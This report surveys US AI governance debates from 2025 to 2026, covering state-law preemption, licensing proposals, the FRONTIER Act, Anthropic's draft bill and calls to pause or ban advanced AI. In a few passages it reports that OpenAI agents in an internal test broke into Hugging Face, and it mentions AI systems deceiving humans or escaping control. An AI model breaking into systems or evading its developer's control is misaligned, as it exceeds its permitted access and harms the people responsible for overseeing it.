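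The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave in place state laws on several subjects, including child safety and state purchases of AI. Five months after the vote, the White House was therefore offering some of what Blackburn had asked for. It released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The same day, the privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast.

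An executive order is much weaker than the moratorium would have been, because a president can direct federal lawyers and, within limits, federal grants, but cannot repeal a state's law. EPIC's Alan Butler made this argument within days of the order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which conflicting state laws would be "impliedly preempted", and EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

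But the threat of a lawsuit can change a law before any court rules. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Colorado's governor and legislators were already unhappy with the original law and had delayed it. Connecticut passed a broad AI law the same year, despite the industry's request for a veto.

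Congress had not overridden state AI laws by December 2026. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, which makes a broad ban on state rules much less likely. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was by then moving towards floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules. The five-year moratorium that Blackburn briefly accepted may turn out to have been the best offer available to companies that wanted one national rule.

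### Coalitions, money and individual judgement

| | SB 1047 | Moratorium on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour before it failed | Both chambers of the legislature | The House, by one vote |
| Where it failed | The governor's desk | The Senate |
| Whom opponents had to persuade | One person | 51 senators |
| What a "no" left in place | No comparable duties on frontier developers | State AI laws, and the power to pass more |
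| What followed | SB 53, a year later | An executive order after five months; no federal statute by December 2026 |
| Who supplied it | Newsom, his experts and the bill's own sponsor | The White House, which had supported the moratorium |

In both cases, people who still wanted a change wrote the replacement, and they learned from the defeat which parts to leave out. The opponents as a group did not write it, although Li had a large part in California's. California's process went much faster because Newsom had promised a new approach and could sign it, while the White House needed Congress, where the senators who had rejected the moratorium could still vote.

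Industry spending alone does not explain both results, though it may explain the veto of SB 1047. Large technology companies and investors fought the bill, and Social Europe (2026) describes Newsom's veto as following opposition from "Big Tech". The companies had direct access to the governor, who could decide without a public roll-call vote. But the moratorium failed in 2025 despite similar backing. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The president's technology advisers also supported it, yet the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it.

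Money may still have mattered in California, where companies were defending the status quo. In the Senate they were trying to change it, which the studies by Baumgartner and colleagues and by McKay suggest is harder. The president's backing should have offset that disadvantage, though, since defenders of the status quo in Baumgartner's sample usually lost when the administration wanted change. The breadth of the coalition against the moratorium may have made the difference, since Republican senators heard objections from Republican governors as well as from Democrats.

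Alternatively, Newsom may have made up his own mind. He had warned in May 2024, before most of the opponents' letters, that California could harm itself by regulating AI too heavily. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month he vetoed SB 1047, so he was not refusing everything the industry disliked. His change of position in 2026 fits this account because he had asked for rules based on evidence in 2024, and by 2026 he had incidents to point to. A less flattering reading is that Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, followed public opinion both times.

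The coalition may still have influenced the governor. Opposition from Pelosi, Lofgren and other Democrats made a veto easier to defend, even if he had already decided on it. Without them, it would have looked like a favour to the industry. His veto message is not enough to tell whether they influenced him, because governors give the reasons they are willing to defend in public, and he set aside his complaint about smaller models a year later.

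The evidence that a coalition changed the result is stronger for the moratorium than for SB 1047. Blackburn accepted a deal on the moratorium, other opponents attacked it, and she withdrew in less than a day. She had her own reasons to listen to them, including a state law she wanted to protect, but the order of events is hard to explain if their objections made no difference. The record does not show that Newsom was about to sign SB 1047 and then changed his mind.

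## Licensing advanced AI: the objections and the alternatives offered

Under a licensing regime, a regulator decides whether an advanced AI model is safe before its developer can release it. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have left that judgment to developers and let the state sue them if they judged badly. Critics of licensing include investors who want almost no rules and campaigners who think no regulator should ever approve such a model.

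### From application to revocation

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a country that requires a licence above 10^26. It applies to the regulator, describing the model, its safeguards and its security against theft. Legislators have to choose whether the company must do this before training the model, before using it internally or only before releasing it. If they require it only before release, the company can run the model on its own computers indefinitely without a licence.

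The regulator, or a laboratory it trusts, then tests the model. Testers might check whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, whether it can break into a protected network, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The regulator can approve the model, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as requiring the developer to sell it only to vetted customers.

Legislators also have to decide whether an application is refused or approved when the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed regulator can stop every model without giving a reason if applications are refused by default, but it stops none if they are approved by default.

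The regulator can revoke a licence when new dangers appear. This works for a model that runs on the company's servers, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would have licensed the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Applicants would have needed programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents.

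The US Congress never enacted the framework. A 2024 bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power, but it also failed. By May 2025 Altman had turned against requiring government approval before release, which he told another Senate committee would be disastrous.

### Large firms and open-weight models

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture investor Marc Andreessen argued that the leading AI companies wanted licensing so that they could form a cartel, with the government keeping out start-ups and open-source rivals. He wanted everyone to be free to compete. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, also feared that a few firms would dominate AI, though she was not writing about licences. Her remedy was to enforce competition law against those firms, so she and Andreessen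 wanted nearly opposite things from the government.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. If an application costs $5 million, it adds 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, which is unlikely to deter anyone. It would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million run, but the threshold would exempt that run.

Training a model to a given capability takes less computation over time. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, stressed this problem in his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*. If the computation needed halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a quarter of that in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch, while lowering it would bring in the smaller firms that the exemption was meant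 to protect. Khan's remedy, unlike Andreessen's, is compatible with a licence, because a competition authority could still act against the large firms in either case.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in 2023 that regulating research and development would be counterproductive and would harm open-weight models. He wanted models to be released freely instead. Open-weight developers have particular reason to fear a licence, because a regulator cannot undo a mistaken approval once a model's weights are public, and so will probably refuse more often.

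A national licence also does little about foreign models. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, puts China's best models only months behind America's, and most of them are open-weight. It concludes that permanently blocking such capabilities would be unworkable. It prefers an evaluation period followed by staggered release, with industry bodies doing the technical work under government supervision.

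Legislators could exempt any model no more capable than those already freely available. That would help a company that publishes its older models, but it would not satisfy LeCun or people who think existing open-weight models are too dangerous.

### Judging a model before anyone uses it

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled a 2023 post *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They have since argued that safety depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on the model itself. A model that writes persuasive emails may help a charity or a fraudster. They would put more effort into *resilience*, which means strengthening whatever an attacker might target, for example by fixing software flaws faster.

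Ball gives a related reason in the Hyperdimensional essay, arguing that nobody yet knows what good safety practice looks like and that developers can only find out by watching large numbers of people use their models. He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that his great fear was locking in a bad arrangement and so causing the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

Critics can object to imperfect tests for opposite reasons. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous. The tests catch four of the five but also wrongly fail about ten of the 95 safe ones, so the regulator refuses about 14 models and approves one that is dangerous. Developers will object to the refusal of safe models, while anyone who thinks a single dangerous model could kill everyone will object to the approval. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to superintelligence,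 takes the latter view. Stricter tests would address his concern only slightly and the developers' not at all, but more accurate tests would help with both.

Other critics prefer liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes. A court then has to judge what happened instead of predicting it, and the developer, who knows the model best, decides which precautions are worthwhile. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* replies that nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, and calls for both licensing and liability.

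The law professor Gabriel Weil tried to solve this problem in a 2024 paper by proposing punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, which no company could pay. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the same release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident of a similar kind, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer face the full risk. Few companies could pay that either, so this version of liability would need compulsory insurance or a cap on how much risk a developer may take, and such a cap starts to resemble a licence.

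### Models, uses and developers

At the hearing where Altman proposed a licence, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Existing agencies would do much of the regulating, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing diagnostic software, for example, and bank regulators overseeing lending.

Rules on uses are easy to combine with a licence, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined them. But people who want only rules on uses think a licence for general-purpose models is unnecessary whatever its terms, so Congress can adopt those rules alongside a licence and still not win their support.

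Some harm also occurs before a developer releases a system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems. The bill might well not have applied to the breach that prompted it because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

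*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers instead of models or uses. A developer's size is easier to establish than a model's capability, and inspectors could look at how the developer uses its models internally. Ball adds in his June essay that developers may soon update their models daily, or separately for each user, so a regulator could hardly approve each version. The drawback is that rules for large developers would not cover small companies, which might also build something dangerous.

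### Distrust of the licensor

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball rejected an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration. He thought the risks too varied for one body to understand, and feared that both the industry and its enemies would put political pressure on it. He preferred laws requiring developers to disclose serious risks, with private organisations checking the developers' claims.

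By June Ball had worked out the second part in more detail. The government would license the private auditors, and several could specialise, for example in cyber risks, biological risks or the internal use of AI to build better AI. They would begin by checking whether developers followed their own published safety plans. Ball accepts as fair the criticism that a developer could write itself an easy plan. He answers that developers currently write the best plans available and that auditors would learn enough to improve them.

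The scheme is closer to a licence than Ball's April article suggests. Under one of his options, the largest developers could operate only if an auditor certified them, so the certificate would function as a licence. The important difference is that several auditors could issue certificates, so no single official could refuse everyone. That protects developers against a hostile president, but it also lets them look for a lenient auditor unless the government supervises the auditors closely.

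Another of Ball's options would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would appeal to developers, but it conflicts with Weil's proposal, which relies on the threat of very large damages.

Some people distrust government control enough to prefer voluntary commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the September 2026 accord between Trump and six technology companies as a positive step in many ways. Common Dreams said the same document amounted to no regulation.

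| Objection to a licence | Change that would help | Who would then object |
|---|---|---|
| It protects large firms | A high threshold | People worried about cheap but dangerous models |
| It harms open-weight models | An exemption for models no stronger than public ones | People who think the public ones are already too dangerous |
| It blocks safe models | Conditional approval and gradual release | Supporters of a halt |
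| It approves dangerous ones | Refusal unless the developer proves safety | Developers and supporters of free release |
| Officials may abuse it | Published criteria and an appeal to a judge | People who want a very fast shutdown |

A sponsor who adopted the first, second, third and fifth changes would satisfy a fair number of moderate critics but lose most supporters of a halt. If she also adopted the fourth, she would lose many of the moderates again.

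### Licensing without a statute

From June 2026 American developers faced something like a licensing regime, though Congress had not passed one. At the start of the month Trump signed an executive order for federal agencies to review new frontier models that developers volunteered. In the middle of the month the government imposed export controls on Fable, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with added safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing Fable from everyone. Then OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic adjusted its safeguards.

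Ball called this an involuntary licensing regime in the Hyperdimensional essay, which he published before the restriction ended. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. The administration had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre and fired him within days. Ball predicted that officials would always refuse if they had no standard to apply. This was too pessimistic, since Fable returned within weeks, but its return did not show what the rules were. Ball was about to take a job at OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome, though Mint's editorial was similarly critical and accused the government of making up rules as it went along.

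Whether critics should support a licensing bill depends on what they expect to happen without it. Suppose a developer values free release at 0, a published licence with appeals at −3 and an unwritten licence at −6. It should oppose the bill if the alternative is free release. But if it expects unwritten restrictions to continue with probability *p*, and free release otherwise, then rejecting the bill is worth −6*p*, and it should support the bill when *p* is above 50 per cent. A developer might have put *p* above 50 per cent in the last week of June and below it in July. Ball compares the industry with cryptocurrency firms, many of which came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration had used its existing powers against them.

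Safety advocates may draw the opposite conclusion. If they assign 0 to having no way to stop a model, 2 to a weak statute, 3 to an unwritten power to stop a model, and 5 to a strong statute, they still want the strong statute. The weak one used to be better than nothing, but if it replaces the unwritten power, it now leaves them worse off.

The critics don't agree on what the status quo is, either. In October Common Dreams wrote that the United States had no licensing, no required tests before deployment and no legal authority to halt a dangerous model. Ball had described a government that could keep any model off the market. Each has a point. The administration did stop Fable, but it used powers that Congress had not designed for the purpose. A court might have ruled against the administration, and a less compliant company might have kept serving American customers.

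### Bills that stop short of a licence

Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, two weeks before the dispute over Fable peaked. According to Roll Call, the draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Ball thought the draft came very close to his own proposal.

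Most of the recorded opposition concerned the three-year override of state laws on developing AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the override would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the override because they expected companies to use it to challenge many other state laws in court.

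The FRONTIER Act kept the parts about frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more Democrats and two more Republicans (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The largest developers would undergo continuing assessment by independent organisations, which would need a licence, according to the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

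In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It had much in common with the FRONTIER Act but gave the government less power:

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audits; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Periodic assessment of developers and their models |
| Status of the assessors | Licensed, for the largest developers | Registered with the Commerce Department |
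| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | May not halt a model on the same grounds | May not halt a model |
| State law | No new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Override in the same three areas |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The bill would also largely end informal licensing, since no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still cite other reasons, such as export control.

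Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to suspend a model even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval addresses distrust of officials well but is poorly suited to emergencies. If a model began attacking hospitals on a Friday night, the FRONTIER Act would allow an immediate order, whereas under Anthropic's draft Commerce would first have to persuade a judge.

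Safety advocates were the loudest critics. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their reactions on his blog, thezvi. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author in 2025, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it would leave people less protected than they are under existing law, because it would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model and make it very hard for federal courts to do so. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could also prevent stronger rules later.

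Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considered the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He later added that auditors might compete to be lenient, since the draft did not require the government to license them, though he preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information. He noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to consider that risk, since the administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

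Bullock and Calvin agreed about most of the draft's defects but disagreed about how it compared with the status quo. Calvin expected more from state courts than Bullock did, though they had not yet stopped a frontier model. His view depended on how willing a state judge would be to halt a model before it had done any harm, and no case had tested that.

Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft bill's section on state law. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. He said the revision would leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. But he also said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation somewhere.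 Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the planned changes on 20 October.

Trahan's outline of 19 November moved the FRONTIER Act closer to what safety advocates want. According to Lau and colleagues, it would let stricter state laws survive and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These changes probably reduce her support among companies that want one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA, the technology trade group, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in favour of even the July version, though its absence does not prove opposition.

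### What the public supports

Polls show very broad support for regulating AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. That figure must include people who want rules on deepfakes, a licence or a ban, so it is weak evidence of support for any one of the three.

Questions about particular designs are more useful. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave voters arguments for and against several proposals before asking for their views. Roughly three-quarters favoured a new federal agency for AI, and about four-fifths favoured having the government test programs that make important decisions about people before they are used. These results show strong support for two parts of a licensing system, although a program that makes such decisions, for example by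 screening job applicants, is rather different from a frontier model.

In the Gallup survey, 72 per cent of respondents also said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, a larger share than chose either the government or the companies. This result fits the FRONTIER Act better than it fits a licence from a federal agency. But respondents could support more than one kind of tester, so choosing independent experts did not mean rejecting a government licence.

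By the autumn of 2026 AI had become an important election issue. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills.

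None of these surveys asked people to choose between a specific bill and existing law. Australians in 1999 also favoured a republic in general, but the referendum still failed. Legislators can be fairly confident from the polls that voters want them to act, but the same voters might not defend a particular licence once its opponents had described the fees, the delays and the officials in charge.

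### The Congress of January 2027

If all the Democrats in the new Congress (at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate) support a bill and every member votes, the bill needs the following help:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

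Winning four Republican votes in the Senate seems feasible. Hawley wrote the 2023 licensing framework with Blumenthal, and several Republicans have sponsored bills on AI safety. But a bill needs one more Republican for each Democrat who refuses to vote for it, so if six Democrats rejected it because it overrode state laws, it would need ten Republicans. Removing the override might win back those six but lose Republicans who want a single national standard.

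Even the Democrats had not settled on one bill. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, planned another to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a federal process to test and verify models. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting a bill on audits and disclosure and had said he would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 4 December AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether a final law should override state laws.

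These proposals overlap, so the disagreement could be small. Warner's tests, Lieu's audits and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could all go into one bill. Incoming members have similar ideas. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and has won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Khanna's prohibition is harder to combine with the rest because it would stop work that the others would only subject to inspection.

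President Trump is a bigger obstacle to the bill than the Senate. He has encouraged the industry to police itself and opposed anything that might slow it down. Overriding his veto would take nearly three times as many Republican senators as passing the bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to fit their proposals to the White House's March framework, though he thought this would make it hard to satisfy their own voters.

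A licensing statute could give Trump another reason to object if it limited his discretion. In an editorial, Mint found it hard to imagine him giving up the power that comes from controlling frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would take away some of that power, and Anthropic's draft would take away more. He might therefore be more willing to sign a bill that gave his Commerce Secretary wide discretion over licences, but such a bill would revive the fears of those who remember what happened to Fable.

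Waiting for a federal law has become easier for people who want strict rules and harder for companies that want uniform ones. Tam notes in *United States* that New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If Congress passes nothing, those laws and California's will apply, and other states may add their own. Safety advocates can therefore reject a weak federal bill and still have the state laws, unless the courts strike them down. A developer that rejects a strong bill will face those same laws and whatever the president decides to do about its next model.

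## Pausing or banning advanced AI: the objections and the alternatives offered

A licensing regime lets a developer go ahead once a regulator is satisfied, but a pause or a ban stops every developer, including the careful ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes that passage in support of a later bill. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

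### The critics of the 2023 letter

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers whose work the letter had cited, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and disclose when text or images were synthetic.

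Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought a pause would hold back useful research. They could accept rules on finished products but not on research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought its proposal was far too weak. In an article for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none.

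All of these people criticised the letter within about three weeks, but they did not all oppose a pause. Going by his own article, Yudkowsky would have supported one, while Ng and LeCun were against it. Gebru and her colleagues did not say whether they preferred a pause to no pause, and a pause would not have prevented the laws they wanted. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that the letter was published.

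In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement, which Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would ban superintelligence permanently, even if scientists later agreed it was safe. Someone who expects researchers to learn how to build it safely could therefore sign the 2025 statement and still reject the bill.

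Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the text of the bill, as introduced, covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. It leaves out other systems that only match human performance, although the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September had included them.

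The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations. The bill would therefore stop work on new models of a size that the 2023 letter would have allowed.

The pause would begin immediately. After the new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote its rules and the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model, obtain a charter, and get approval for release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify its own functions.

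People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Companies can now keep training while Congress and the agencies argue, but under the bill they would have to wait. The industry would therefore have a strong reason to want the rules finished quickly. A Senate majority that wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm the department's secretary.

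Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Unless Congress passes the bill before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They probably will, since Casar was still promoting it on 30 November.

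### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build better ones, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also wanted to slow down because he was alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

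Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states, which he accepted would be much harder. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Musk also backed Amodei, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

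On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
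- A powerful new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to build more advanced ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei would leave states largely free to pass stronger laws, unlike the draft bill Anthropic showed Congress in October, but he still opposes a pause. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian countries to build advanced AI first or the world to lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

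Anthropic has already slowed some of its work. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and for 14 days it bars a new frontier model from helping to develop future ones, except on safety work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This restraint is recent, though. Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) from the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

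Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each model and uses each model to help build the next. With no waiting period, it could build about six a year. Anthropic's 14-day rule would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to two or three. The wait matters more as building gets faster. Even if the company could build a model in a day, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four a year. But if each of those four made research 50 per cent faster than the last, research would still be about five times as fast after a year (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1).

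### Too weak for some critics and too strong for others

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thought the waiting periods were too short. He said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but "laws are better", and again called for a ban.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, rejected case-by-case approval of models because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". The plan would then be worse than having no plan if the stamp reassured people who would otherwise have demanded a halt.

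Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had found Anthropic's October draft reasonable but weak, agreed with many of Amodei's principles but did not trust the company to lobby for them. He proposed that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei had described, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to set an example of safety also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the example itself is "woefully inadequate".

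President Trump rejected slowing down, telling the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, objecting that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy without discussing the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, warned that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

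Critics who distrust Amodei do not always distrust regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also argued that the industry should not police itself, but he called the status quo "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Rules against conflicts of interest among evaluators would help with his complaint and Hot Air's, though neither critic has said such rules would be enough.

The table below lists each person's first choice and their answers to two comparisons with the status quo. An entry is "unknown" where the answer is unclear from the person's reported statements.

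| Person or group | First choice | Prefers a ban or pause to the status quo? | Prefers slower development to the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban, and a pause until there are rules | Yes | Unknown |
| AI company employees who endorsed their bill | A ban on superintelligence | Yes | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky, in 2023 | An indefinite worldwide halt | Yes, even for six months | Unknown |
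| Westover and Sheffield | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; they fear Amodei's plan could backfire |
| Yoon | Unknown; tighter limits than Amodei's | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bullock | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, under a strong law |
| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | A "more measured approach" than the bill, and a deal with China | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amodei | Slower development, required by law | No | Yes |
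| Altman | Unknown | Unknown | Yes in principle; his view of the November plan is unknown |
| Karpf | Regulation from outside the industry | Unknown | Unknown |
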